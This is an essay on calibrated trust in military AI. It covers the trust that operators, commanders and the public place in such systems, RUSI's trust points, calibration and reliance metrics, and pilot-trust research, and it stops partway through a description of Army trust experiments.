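# Calibrated trust in military AI: what operators, commanders and the public need to trust, and what explanations add

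## Who is asked to trust what

Trust in military artificial intelligence (AI) is people's willingness to depend on AI systems in war, where a mistake can kill. Armed forces use these systems to search imagery, sort intelligence reports, suggest courses of action and shoot down incoming missiles. Since about 2019, officials and researchers, many of them in the United States and Britain, have argued that this use depends on the trust of the operators who work with a system, the commanders who authorise its use, and the public in whose name they act. Many add that these groups will trust AI if it gives reasons for its outputs. Whether a system deserves that trust is a separate question, since a force can trust a poor system completely or leave a good one unused.

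### An example and some terms

Suppose a surveillance drone films a road, and a program marks one lorry in the footage as a military vehicle. The analyst watching the feed is the operator. She can look at the picture, but she cannot see the images the program was trained on, or tell from her screen whether it works as well in dust and low sun as it did in testing. So she takes the label at least partly on trust. Fighter pilots already work this way. King's College London's *We Need to Talk About Trust*, a blog post on defence AI, describes a pilot who receives a ready-made targeting solution from a suite of sensors and cannot question the data behind it. The pilot makes the final decision, but it is hard to say what assurance the pilot adds.

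The commander may never see the footage. He receives a report of a military vehicle at a certain place and has to decide whether to attack it. He trusts the analyst, as well as the lawyers, testers and purchasing officials who cleared the program for use. He has some right to trust them. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* says that the state must judge whether the weapons it acquires are legally and ethically acceptable, and that commanders may start by assuming it has done so.

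The citizen sees neither the footage nor the report, and hears of the strike on the news, if at all. She takes broader things on trust: that somebody chose a tolerable rate of error, that the program's designers favoured sparing people in doubtful cases, and that a record exists if the lorry turns out to have carried farm workers.

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system when a mistake would do harm. Scholars have not agreed on one definition. Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, an introduction for people who test US military systems, report more than a hundred definitions of trust in technology and more than sixty proposed measures for AI and autonomous systems. Most of the definitions involve vulnerability. *What does "trust" mean in relation to AI systems?*, a training card made with the British defence ministry's science laboratory, takes its definition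 from a 1998 paper by Denise Rousseau and colleagues, who describe trust as "the intention to accept vulnerability" based on positive expectations of another's intentions or behaviour.

Trustworthiness is the set of properties of a system, and of those who build and run it, that make trust in it deserved. Reliance is whether a person accepts, checks or overrides an output. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, a review of the psychology by Everett, Claessens and colleagues, distinguishes trust, trustworthiness and reliance. The analyst, for example, may distrust the program and still accept its labels because forty more are waiting. Psychologists and engineers call her trust calibrated when it rises and falls with how well the program does the task at hand.

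Explainability is the degree to which people can understand the reasons given for an output and those reasons reflect how the system produced it. If the software highlights a gun mount on the lorry, the analyst understands at once, but the gun mount may have had no part in the classification. In *Trust in AI*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, Balis and O'Neill (2022) describe an explanation as "a story about a decision" and add that even a compelling one need not be true. Traceability is less demanding, requiring only that records of data, design, testing and use allow investigators to reconstruct an outcome afterwards. A log can show which version of the program ran, which frame it labelled and who accepted the label, even if nobody knows why the program produced that label.

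The lorry program is a decision-support system, which describes, predicts or recommends while a person decides. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Both can use the same classifier. In a case study from the European Defence Agency, a drone operator flies over her own troops towards the front and must be absolutely certain that the drone's autonomous engagement mode is off, because its AI cannot tell friend from foe when both sides drive similar vehicles. She is right to distrust that mode there while still flying the drone.

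Balis and O'Neill doubt that the label "decision support" should reassure anyone. They ask whether humans have more agency in a lethal decision based on data that an algorithm has mined, sifted and interpreted than in one a machine carries out entirely. Humans probably do have somewhat more, if the analyst has time to check the target and the authority to say no. The distinction between decision support and full autonomy shows where a person could intervene, but whether they do depends on how much they rely on the algorithm.

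### The three-part claim

The wording that assigns each group its own object of trust comes from Kathleen Hicks, then US deputy defence secretary, who opened a Pentagon symposium on AI on 22 June 2021. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Deputy Defense Secretary Announces New Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2021), she said that operators have to learn to trust what AI systems produce, commanders have to trust the legal, ethical and moral basis of "explainable AI", and the American public has to trust the values that the department has built into each application. A month earlier she had signed a memorandum, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Implementing Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Department of Defense* (2021), which paired military advantage with the confidence of "end-users, warfighters, and the American public".

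Dividing trust by audience predates the speech. In a 2019 public call for ideas, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence asked what the government should do so that the public, end users, strategic decision-makers and allies trust AI for national security. The question appears in the editor's note to one of the replies, *The Devil You Know*, by two US Navy officers, Clark and McLemore (2019).

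Clark and McLemore rest the public's trust on accountability, and explanation plays little part in it. They want a named human to answer for every automated system, as someone does for the marked and monitored minefields in South Korea. They want trained military operators, not vendors, to certify what a system may do. After an accident, they want investigators to ask whether the AI was appropriate, whether the crew used it correctly and whether it did anything unexpected. They accept that nobody may understand what a system is doing in a fight, and they foresee commanders releasing "unrestrained AI", which acts too fast for people to follow, when an attack leaves no time for anything slower.

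Other writers list the audiences differently. Balis and O'Neill name operators, commanders, political leaders and the public. *Trusting technology to wage war* (2024), a critical article on the politics of trust, lists defence personnel, the public, and allies and partners. *Trust by Design?*, a paper from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, lists soldiers, commanders and diplomats, and describes the diplomats as wanting to reassure adversaries as well. The British-American research programme behind DAIS's *Achieving Rapid Trust of Adaptable Artificial Intelligence Systems* distinguishes six user roles and says that trust calibration must suit the role. Hicks's list of three leaves out allies, although Western forces expect to fight large wars in coalitions and, as Balis and O'Neill note, partners may disagree about which uses of AI are acceptable.

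The idea that explanations serve all three groups comes from combining two speakers' remarks. In the speech, Hicks mentioned "explainable AI" only in connection with commanders. At the same symposium, General Richard Clarke, then head of US Special Operations Command, urged the department to adopt explainable AI because understanding how algorithms work would build trust with operators and the American public. *2021 DoD AI Symposium* (2021), from JAIC, the Pentagon's AI centre at the time, summarises his remarks.

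Set out as an argument, the claim runs like this:

1. People should not use, authorise or accept a military AI system unless they have warranted trust in it.
2. Operators, commanders and the public each need to trust a different thing: the outputs, the legal and ethical basis for use, and the values in the system.
3. Explanations supply the evidence that each group needs.

If all of that is true, armed forces should make their AI explainable, which will give each group grounds for its trust.

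Adding the word "warranted" is charitable. Hicks spoke only of groups that "must come to trust", and Razin and Alexander report that the department's 2022 responsible-AI strategy names the trust of warfighters, leaders and the public as its desired end state. A department could reach that end state through good publicity. Razin and Alexander, one of whom works in the Pentagon's operational test office, object that maximising trust produces over-trust and that vendors have a commercial interest in doing this. Without the word "warranted", the argument is a case for persuasion, and its goal would be met even if the public trusted a bad system.

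Different groups do seem to need different evidence to trust a system. Razin and Alexander hold that an operator needs to know what a system is for and when it can do it, and has less need to know exactly how it works, whereas a tester during development needs to see much further into the algorithm. Public trust may depend more on whether the software seems fair. But the claim is that groups differ in what they trust, and that division is less clear. Razin and Alexander describe three expectations that recur in research on trust: that the trusted party is competent, that it keeps to norms and laws, and that it shares one's goal. These roughly match Hicks's outputs, legal foundations and values, but one person can hold all three. The analyst also cares whether the strike is lawful, and the citizen also cares whether the lorry is a military one. The three-part wording is best read as describing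 which concern matters most to each group.

The link between explanation and trust is the assumption most open to challenge. Razin and Alexander call it a widespread myth that trust follows automatically once AI is more transparent and explainable. Seeing clearly that a system performs badly ought to lower trust in it, and the explanation would then have succeeded. The assumption has nonetheless shaped what defence researchers work on. *Building Trust in Human-Machine Teams*, from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, reports that they have preferred to "build trust into the system" through transparency, explainability and reliability, and have seldom studied trust itself.

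Each premise can be false while the others are true. Operators might need warranted trust but get it from test results, so that explanations add nothing. Commanders might have excellent explanations of a program that no lawyer has reviewed. The evidence below on each premise comes from experiments, test regimes, the law of armed conflict, opinion surveys and recent operations.

### RUSI's five trust points

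Balis and O'Neill also divide trust another way, by the stage at which it can break down. Their paper appeared jointly with QinetiQ, a company that sells technology to armed forces, and it draws on published literature and on interviews between September 2021 and February 2022. It is a framework for thinking, and the authors ran no experiment to test it. They identify five "trust points":

- Deployment trust concerns the purpose. Society, the military organisation and the individual user must each accept AI in this job, whether because they want it there or because they think it inevitable.
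- Data trust concerns the inputs. Defence struggles to classify, store and share its own data consistently, open-source data is harder still to vouch for, and a capable enemy will try to plant false data.
- Process trust concerns the way the system handles the data, together with the human routines around it, including training.
- Output trust concerns the results. It comes most easily where someone can check, as with the position of one's own units, and least easily with inferences about an enemy's intentions.
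- Organisational system trust, also called ecosystem trust, concerns headquarters, command structures and safeguards. The authors think this the hardest to achieve and arguably the most critical.

Balis and O'Neill illustrate process trust with an example that doesn't involve AI. When the French Army began packing parachutes by machine, its parachute regiments lost confidence in them. The army then insisted that the machine's supervisor jump with a randomly chosen machine-packed parachute, and confidence recovered. Nobody had explained the machine to the paratroopers, but they had seen someone who knew it risk his life on its work. Balis and O'Neill call this transitive trust, meaning trust in a thing that comes from trust in a person. They think it accounts for much of the confidence in the simple AI tools that British defence uses, whose users often know the developers, and they expect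 it to weaken as the tools spread to people who don't know the developers.

The five points, they write, are "multiplicative": if trust at one of them is zero, the whole is zero. Taken literally, the rule is

overall trust = deployment × data × process × output × organisation

with each factor between 0 and 1. Suppose every factor stands at 0.9. The average is 0.9, but the product is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. For an overall figure of 0.9, each point would need to reach about 0.98. Balis has said, in an article from QinetiQ, that trust is rarely absolute and that expecting 100 per cent at any point is unrealistic. If she is right, the product always comes out below the weakest single point, so an organisation that looks fairly good everywhere can still have a low total.

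The veto is the sound idea here. An analyst who trusts everything about the lorry program except its data has no good reason to act on the label, even if the other marks are high, and averaging the marks would hide that.

The figure of 0.59 means little unless someone can measure trust at all five points on comparable scales with a true zero, and it is far from obvious what 0.9 would mean for trust in a headquarters. Treating the factors as the chance that each stage works as it should doesn't justify multiplying them either, because the stages would have to fail independently, and bad data cause bad outputs. The product also depends on how many factors one counts. Process trust covers both software and human routines, and counting these separately at 0.9 each lowers the product to 0.53 for the same system. And since the factors describe trust, an enthusiastic force could score close to 1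 on all five for a system that deserves much less. Balis and O'Neill use the rule only to say that trust levels may vary from point to point so long as overall trust stays positive.

### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Some writers argue that the word "trust" should not be applied to AI at all. Bryson (2018), in *AI & Global Governance*, a short essay for the United Nations University, argues that trust is a relationship between peers, in which one party believes another's promises without knowing for certain what the other will do. In her view, no one can trust AI because it is a set of techniques for developing software, and its only peers are other such techniques, which do not trust anything. Mark Ryan reaches a similar conclusion in a paper summarised by Pedeferri (2021) in *In AI We Trust*. He argues that the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI wrongly assume that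 AI has the capacity to be trusted.

Bryson's more important argument is that nobody should need to trust AI. Engineers can establish how likely a system is to perform its task, and the people behind it can answer for the damage it does. She does not accept complexity as an excuse, because societies hold banks and governments responsible through accounts and logs of who did what and why, even though the brains of the people inside them are far harder to inspect than any software. She wants software developers to keep similar records of who wrote what code, when and why, which libraries and hardware they used, and how they tested the system before release and monitored it afterwards. She would hold developers liable if they cannot show such diligence. In the terms above, she would replace trust with traceability and known performance.

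Balis and O'Neill answer this objection by defining trust in AI as positive expectations about how the system will behave, with no assumption about its motives. They add that the trusted party will often be the system and its provider together. This is enough to answer the point about peers, because people do speak of trusting a rope or a dog, and we would learn nothing about ropes by ruling that out. The definition doesn't address the argument about accountability, but it doesn't need to, because a person can expect a program to behave well and also want someone to answer for it.

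Bryson's position is harder to maintain in the military setting, which her essay does not discuss. She assumes that one can know how likely a system is to do its task. Balis and O'Neill point out that finance gets this knowledge from constant trading, while armed forces meet their adversaries sporadically, collect little data from real operations and often wait a long time to see what a decision caused. The analyst therefore acts on an estimate that nobody has been able to check under the conditions she faces. Logs help after the strike, but before it she must be willing to depend on the system to some extent without full knowledge, whether or not one calls that trust.

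In *Trust but Verify*, Roff and Danks (2018) accept that people can trust artefacts and ask which kind of trust a weapon calls for. One kind depends only on judging the trusted party to be predictable or reliable, and it suits any artefact. The other kind, which people extend to one another, rests on understanding the other's values, beliefs and dispositions. A soldier who knows how a comrade thinks can guess what he will do in a situation neither has met before, whereas a track record doesn't help in conditions it doesn't cover.

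In their slides for the talk *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, Roff and Danks define autonomous weapons as machines that identify, select and engage targets without intervention from an operator, and that also recognise shifts in context and make plans beyond a local goal. They thought such machines would probably arrive in the near future. According to the British training card, they argue that these adaptive weapons need the deeper, interpersonal kind of trust, but that the ways armed forces buy systems, train people and deploy both do not let that trust develop. They recommend training in how the system reaches decisions, designs that operators can understand, and continuous evaluation.

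The lorry program makes no plans, so by this reasoning predictability is the right standard for it, and a good record in similar conditions could justify the analyst's trust without any explanation. Explanations matter more as the machine meets situations its testers never tried. Even then, a program probably doesn't have values in the way a comrade does. People set its priorities and limits by choosing its training data, objectives and rules, so understanding them largely means understanding what those people wanted and how well they achieved it. Bryson's insistence on the humans behind the system therefore applies most strongly to the commander and the citizen. When they trust a legal basis or a set of values, they are trusting lawyers, officers, ministers and companies, who can make promises and break them.

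Lawyers and diplomats mostly avoid the word trust. In *Reconciling trust and control in the military use of artificial intelligence*, McFarland writes that developers aim for systems that deserve trust, and so accept some uncertainty about what a system will do, whereas legal debate is about how humans can keep control. Trust hardly comes up in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, which deal with measures such as limits on the area and duration of operation, requirements for predictability and training, and a human's ability to switch the weapon off. He says existing law barely addresses what relationship must hold between people and the weapons they operate, so the habits of engineers and diplomats are forming the norms, and the two groups understand that relationship differently.

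To bring trust and control together, McFarland borrows cautiously from research on organisations, which is about relations between people. Some of that research treats trust and control as substitutes: the less a manager trusts a subordinate, the more formal control she needs. Other work treats them as complements that strengthen each other. Balis and O'Neill want a balance between the two, but argue that insisting on "meaningful human control" no longer solves the problem of acceptance, because more oversight of the technology will not prevent its misuse. McFarland proposes separate roles for control and trust. The law sets outer limits without intruding unduly on how a system stays within them, and designers ensure that operators never have to trust the system beyond those limits.

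For the lorry program, that might mean a fixed valley, a fixed period and a person who can reject any label. Within those limits the analyst depends on the classifier, and her trust ought to match its record there. McFarland recognizes a drawback, which is that lawmakers would have to state limits in terms that fit the way people trust machines. That is easy for a boundary on a map but much harder for the distinction between military and civilian lorries, which the program was meant to draw.

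## What calibrated trust is and how it is measured

Much defence research on calibrated trust draws on Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), which examines why people often rely on machines at the wrong times. Pilots who trusted an autopilot failed to take over as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty followed a faulty navigation system off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Some paper-mill operators made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Human-factors researchers use "misuse" for relying on a machine when one shouldn't, and "disuse" for rejecting one that would help. Lee and See argue that both depend partly on how well people's trust matches what the machine can do.

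They treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour that depends on more than trust. An analyst may trust a program that labels lorries but leave it off because starting it takes longer than looking at the picture herself. Researchers studying her trust therefore have to decide whether to measure her attitude or her behaviour.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See use a graph with the machine's capability along the bottom and the person's trust up the side. Trust is calibrated on the diagonal, where the two match. The person trusts the machine too much above the diagonal and too little below it.

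Resolution is how finely a person's trust separates different levels of capability. It matters because trust can match capability on average and still be wrong in particular conditions. Suppose the lorry program gets 95% of its labels right at noon and 60% at dusk, and the analyst expects 80% at noon and 75% at dusk. If she works equally often at both hours, her expectation and the program's accuracy both average 77.5%. Yet she trusts the program too little at noon and too much at dusk, by 15 percentage points each time.

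Specificity is the degree to which her trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular time. With high functional specificity, she trusts each part of the system according to how well that part works. If the program is good at finding vehicles but poor at telling military ones from civilian ones, she accepts the boxes it draws around vehicles but doubts its labels. People often fail to do this. Razin and Alexander describe a bias called contagion, in which a failure in one function lowers trust in other parts, whether or not they share the fault. With high temporal specificity, her trust changes with momentary conditions, such as dust blowing across the road, as well as with slow changes over months.

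Lee and See sort the information people need to calibrate their trust into performance (what the machine does and how reliably), process (how its algorithms work) and purpose (why its designers built it). Explanations mostly provide information about process, while test results provide information about performance. Lee and See report that trust based on only one of these kinds of information can be fragile, which is a reason to want both explanations and test results.

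A trusting person does not necessarily over-trust a particular machine. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman on people who scored high or low for complacency, meaning a general tendency to trust automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, the high scorers detected 53.4% of its failures and the low scorers 18.7%. Lee and See suggest, as a hypothesis to be tested, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine they are using. A force that screened out trusting recruits to prevent over-trust might lose some of the people best at monitoring automation.

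The diagonal has a practical problem, which is that trust and capability need a common scale. Nobody can say whether "I trust this system somewhat" lies above or below an accuracy of 85%. Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, a set of slides on fighter pilots from the American company SoarTech, borrows a solution from the researchers Okamura and Yamada. It expresses everything as a probability of success:

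- P_auto is the probability that the machine will succeed at the task.
- P_man is the probability that the person would succeed without it.
- P_trust is the person's own estimate of P_auto.

A person over-trusts the machine when P_trust > P_man > P_auto, meaning he thinks it is better than he is when it is worse than he is. He under-trusts it when P_trust < P_man < P_auto. Under this definition, an error in trust counts as miscalibration only if it leads him to choose the wrong one to do the job. Suppose a pilot believes the autopilot wins 90% of dogfights, when it wins 80% and he would win 60%. He is right to leave it in control and does not count as over-trusting, although he is above the diagonal on Lee and See's graph, where trust exceeds the machine's capability. His error would still matter if he used the 90% figure to decide whether to enter the fight.

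### The program's confidence in itself

Machine-learning engineers also use "calibration" for a property of the software. Many classifiers give a confidence score with each label, and a classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that about 90% of the labels scored 0.9 are correct. An analyst can still over-trust a calibrated classifier, for example by treating a score of 0.7 as a certainty, and can sensibly discount the scores of an overconfident one.

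The usual summary is the expected calibration error. Engineers sort a large number of test labels into bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of labels that were right, and average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

expected calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of labels in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a program produces 1,000 labels. It gives 600 of them a confidence of 0.9 and gets 480 right, an accuracy of 0.8. It gives the other 400 a confidence of 0.6 and gets 240 right, an accuracy of 0.6. The error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.06.

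A low calibration error can mislead. In a valley where 70% of vehicles are civilian, a program that called every vehicle civilian with a confidence of 0.7 would have an error of zero but be useless for finding targets, because it lacks resolution, much as the analyst did at noon and dusk. Errors can also cancel within a bin if the program is overconfident in dust and underconfident in clear air. The figure describes only the vehicles in the test, which may not resemble those on the road today.

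Accurate confidence scores can still help people calibrate their trust. Taylor's slides cite a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter in which people who saw a continually updated display of a system's confidence calibrated their trust better than people who knew only its overall reliability. The display would presumably have misled its users if the system's confidence had been wrong.

### What an alarm is worth

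How far the analyst should believe an alarm depends on the detector and on what share of the vehicles on the road are military. Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 90%, so it raises an alarm for 90 of every 100 military vehicles, and a specificity of 95%, so it stays silent for 95 of every 100 civilian ones. These are respectable figures for a difficult task.

If 10,000 vehicles pass and 2% of them are military, the detector raises an alarm for 180 of the 200 military vehicles and for 5% of the 9,800 civilian vehicles, which is 490. Of the 670 alarms, about 27% are correct and the rest are for civilian vehicles.

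If 30% of the vehicles are military, the same detector raises 2,700 correct alarms and 350 false ones, and about 89% of its alarms are right. In general, where b is the share of vehicles that are military,

p(military | alarm) = sensitivity × b / [sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b)]

The detector is the same on both roads, and its overall accuracy barely differs. Counting both the vehicles it flags and those it doesn't, it is right about 95% of the time on the first road and 93.5% on the second. An analyst who applies the manual's "95% accurate" to each alarm will trust alarms far too much on the first road, where few vehicles are military. But she can trust the absence of an alarm there almost completely, since only 20 of the 9,330 vehicles the detector doesn't flag are military, about 0.2%. On the second road the figure is 4.3%. Calibrated trust in this detector therefore means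 trusting an alarm less, and the absence of one more, as the share of military vehicles falls.

The same arithmetic affects confidence scores. If engineers tune the program on data from the second road, it may attach a score of 0.89 to its alarms and be perfectly calibrated there. If the unit then uses it on the first road, only 27% of those alarms will be right, but the screen will still show 0.89. The analyst cannot correct for this unless she knows how common military vehicles were in the test data and has an estimate of how common they are where she is working. An enemy who hides his vehicles or moves them at night makes that estimate harder.

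### How sure is sure enough

Whether an analyst should ignore a 27% alarm depends on what they would do about it and how harmful each kind of mistake would be.

Let p be the probability that the alarm is right. If she accepts a wrong alarm, the cost is C_accept. If she rejects a right one, the cost is C_reject. Her expected cost from accepting is (1 − p) × C_accept, because she pays only when the alarm is wrong, and her expected cost from rejecting is p × C_reject. Accepting is cheaper when

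(1 − p) × C_accept < p × C_reject

Adding p × C_accept to both sides gives C_accept < p × (C_accept + C_reject), and so the rule is to act if

p > C_accept / (C_accept + C_reject)

Suppose accepting the alarm means sending a second sensor to look. A wasted flight counts as a loss of 1 unit, and ignoring a real military vehicle counts as a loss of 4. The threshold for accepting an alarm is then 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, and the 27% alarm exceeds it. Sending the sensor has an expected loss of about 0.73, compared with 1.08 for doing nothing.

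For an attack, suppose that wrongly accepting an alarm does nine times as much harm as wrongly rejecting one. The threshold becomes 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9, and even the 89% alarm falls short. An operator with calibrated trust would therefore act on the weak alarm in the first situation but not on the strong one in the second. A commander can't judge whether his analysts trust the detector enough without also considering what action they would take on its alarms.

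The law of targeting sets conditions that this calculation leaves out. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, so a commander who could send a second sensor may not skip it because the first alarm passed a threshold. Some attacks are unlawful even when the target is certainly military, because of the harm they would do to civilians nearby. The rule also requires a value for C_accept, so someone would have to decide how many missed military vehicles are as bad as striking one lorry full of farm workers. In targeting, the rule should probably be used only for minor, reversible steps, such as taking another look.

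### Counting what operators do

Testers can count reliance directly if they know the right answers. In a test with 200 trials, for example, an AI labels each case military or civilian and is right in 160 of them. An operator sees each label and either accepts it or chooses the other. Over-reliance is the share of the AI's 40 errors that she accepts, and under-reliance is the share of its 160 correct labels that she rejects.

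| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels accepted, of 160 | 150 | 140 |
| Errors accepted, of 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Labels accepted overall | 90% | 75% |
| Over-reliance | 75% | 25% |
| Under-reliance | about 6% | 12.5% |
| Joint accuracy | 80% | 85% |

Operator A is right in 160 of the 200 trials, accepting 150 correct labels and rejecting 10 wrong ones. The AI alone is also right in 160. Her check does not improve accuracy because she catches ten of the AI's errors but introduces ten of her own. Operator B accepts fewer labels and is right more often, but if the force measured success by how often people accept the AI's output, it would prefer A.

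B rejects twice as many correct labels as A, ten more in all, but accepts twenty fewer incorrect ones. She is therefore the better operator unless a wrongful rejection is more than twice as bad as a wrongful acceptance. By the figures above, this is the case for a second sensor flight, so A would be preferable there.

Accepting an AI's labels only as often as the AI is right doesn't help an operator unless she can tell which labels to reject. Suppose an AI gets 80% of 200 labels right, and she accepts 80% of them at random. On average, she will accept 128 of the correct labels and reject 8 of the wrong ones, which gives her an accuracy of 68%, compared with 80% if she had accepted everything. When she has no idea which labels are wrong, the best she can do in this task is to accept them all.

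These counts leave out what the operator would have decided alone. If she had already judged the lorry to be military, her agreement with the AI is not evidence that she relied on it. Schemmer and colleagues, who study how people use AI advice, address this by having each person answer, see the AI's advice, then answer again. They calculate two ratios. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their first answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong.

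Operator A shows why the first answer matters. Suppose that in 20 of the AI's 40 errors, she would have made the same mistake without it. In the other 20, she was right at first, then kept her answer ten times and switched to the AI's ten times, so her relative self-reliance is 50%. Her over-reliance in the table is higher, at 75%, because it includes the 20 cases in which she had no correct answer to keep. For those cases she needs better training in recognising vehicles, and training her to be sceptical of AI would do little.

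Asking people for a first answer takes time and makes them think before they see the advice, which may change how they use it. An air-defence crew with seconds to act can do this in a simulator but never in combat. Behavioural measures in general also require someone to know what every target really was, and in war people often learn this late or never. These measures also don't show why people acted as they did, since an operator may accept the system's labels out of trust or because they are overloaded.

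### What questionnaires can tell

Researchers most often measure trust as an attitude by asking people about it. The best-known questionnaire, published by Jian, Bisantz and colleagues in 2000, has twelve statements about a system, such as that it is dependable or that the respondent is wary of it. People rate their agreement with each on a seven-point scale. The questionnaire is inexpensive and works for almost any machine, but it is poorly suited to weapons. One statement is that the system's actions will have a harmful or injurious outcome. Agreement is meant to indicate distrust, but a soldier may agree with that statement about a missile because he trusts it to work.

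Razin and Alexander advise test designers on how to choose among the many trust questionnaires. A single-factor questionnaire gives one score for whether a person trusts the system, while a multi-factor one breaks trust into parts and can help explain why. Short questionnaires suit tasks that people can interrupt only briefly. Longer ones suit the time before and after a mission, but too many questions tire people and make the data worse. Surveys capture only what people are aware of, so Razin and Alexander recommend combining them with measures of behaviour and physiology.

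The combination matters because attitude and behaviour don't always match. Some experiments that Razin and Alexander cite suggest that people under stress will follow a robot into danger even when they don't trust it. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report on research needs, observes that many studies concerned with performance define trust as reliance or compliance. Other studies don't define trust in their protocols, and *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, a survey of experimental methods, warns that this makes their findings hard to interpret or compare. A claim that a feature "increases trust" may therefore mean that people liked the system more, that they obeyed it more, or both.

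A questionnaire score alone also can't show whether trust is calibrated. An average of 5.5 out of 7 might be too high for one detector and too low for another. Researchers can still learn from the scores if they vary the system's performance and ask again. If trust stays at 5.5 when accuracy falls from 95% to 60%, its resolution is poor, even if researchers don't know what level of accuracy would justify a 5.5.

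### Pilots and sensors

Asking a pilot about his trust during a dogfight is impractical, and if he is asked afterwards, the result may colour his memory. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, took up this problem in its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme. According to Defense One's *US Military Testing Whether Human Pilots Can Trust Robot Wingmen* (2019), DARPA expected pilots to soon fly alongside capable drones and work more like team captains, so it wanted to test how well pilots and AI would trust each other in one of the hardest tasks in flying.

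Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human*, a trade-press report, says that SoarTech led the first phase of the trust research, with partners including the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory. The team combined data on how pilots used the system with physiological data to model their trust. The planned next step was to assess calibration by comparing that trust with what the dogfighting software could do.

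Taylor's slides show how a team might do both at once. Software flies the aircraft in a simulated dogfight while the pilot attends to other tasks and takes over whenever he wants. Sensors record his heart rate, skin conductance and gaze direction. The researchers also note when he takes control and how much attention he gives his other tasks. A separate assessor estimates how well the software is likely to do, based on its record in similar situations. If the pilot's trust doesn't match that estimate, his headset display can give him cues, some of which should encourage him to trust the software less.

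SoarTech built such a display in virtual reality and interviewed pilots about it. One indicator showed whether the aircraft was in an offensive, neutral or defensive position. Another gave the chance of winning within the next 30 seconds, and a third warned of upcoming sharp manoeuvres. The pilots found the position indicator useful, although some wanted to see it only when they were on the defensive. The manoeuvre warning was not fully working when they tried it. The chance of winning was hard to compute, and Taylor notes that the estimate has to be reliable to be useful. The software reassessed its position several times a second, so the designers had to slow the display down so that people could follow it.

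That difficulty with the win estimate seems more serious than any shortcoming of the sensors, because even a perfect reading of the pilot's trust gives only one of the two coordinates on Lee and See's graph. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025) proposes one way to get the other, using an algorithm that learns from experience in which contexts following an AI is beneficial. On three datasets, decisions that used this indicator scored 10 to 38% higher on the measures of reward. But the algorithm requires data on the outcomes of past decisions, and Balis and O'Neill pointed out that armed forces often wait a long time to learn those outcomes.

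Unlike questionnaires, sensors can follow a person continuously without interrupting the work, but their readings are ambiguous. A pilot's heart may race because he distrusts the software, because the aircraft is turning hard, or because someone is shooting at him. If he keeps looking at the software's display, he may doubt it or he may just be doing his job. Researchers can reduce the ambiguity by collecting several kinds of data and changing one thing at a time. At USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, 24 Army aviators each flew four sessions of a multitasking test with an automated assistant. The researchers varied whether the display explained what the automation was doing and whether the pilots chose when to hand over to it. They recorded performance, workload ratings, heart signals, pupil size and eye movements. This design lets them compare each pilot with himself,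 but workload also affects pupils and hearts, so they still have to separate its effects from those of trust.

Smith and Schnell, in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, report on work that ACE partly funded. Adding a system to calibrate pilots' attention improved their performance, lowered their workload and raised their trust. The better performance is encouraging, but the higher trust is an improvement only if the pilots had trusted the aircraft too little before, and would be worrying if they had already trusted it too much.

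### Designing a test of calibration

In 2019 MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, published guidance on evaluating calibrated trust, by McDermott and ten Brink. It recommends that testers find points where the automation does especially well or badly and check whether people's reliance changes there. For the lorry program, a tester might prepare one hour of clear footage from a road with plenty of military traffic and another of dusty footage from a road with almost none. If the analyst accepts alarms equally often in both, her trust isn't calibrated, even if her answers to a questionnaire are sensible. The test would be more useful if she weren't told which hour was difficult.

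Most of MITRE's other material concerns the system and the people who design it. *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) helps engineers write requirements for machines that work with people. *ELATE* (MITRE, 2024) lists questions for development teams, such as how to involve users early enough, with space to record how the team will know it has dealt with each one. One example describes an AI for intelligence analysis that became more trustworthy because domain experts helped to design it. *Measuring AIES Trustworthiness* (Pomales, 2025) offers checklists for judging how rigorous a programme's requirements are and whether they will make the system more trustworthy. These documents help a team build a system that deserves trust, but the team could complete all of them and still not know whether any operator's trust was calibrated. The test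 at known strong and weak points shows whether people can tell when the system deserves their trust.

### What the Pentagon's trust centre has measured

In 2023 the Pentagon set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) for this purpose at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. GovCIO Media's *DOD is Standing Up a Pilot Center to Help Assess AI Trustworthiness* reports that Kim Sablon, then the Pentagon's principal director for trusted AI and autonomy, announced the centre and called it one of the "critical steps" towards dealing with different levels of interaction between humans and autonomous machines.

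The most detailed account of its measurements comes from the US Army's Tactical Behavior Research Laboratory at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey, which took on the job of measuring soldiers' trust in AI-enabled weapons. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe six events with 114 soldiers, most of them infantry:

- In a tabletop exercise, 13 soldiers planned attacks with no robots, then with the four armed four-legged robots and five lethal drones that the Army might have in 2030, then with the larger numbers it might have in 2040.
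- Ten soldiers with long experience of autonomous systems watched demonstrations of four drones, handled them and heard explanations of their failures.
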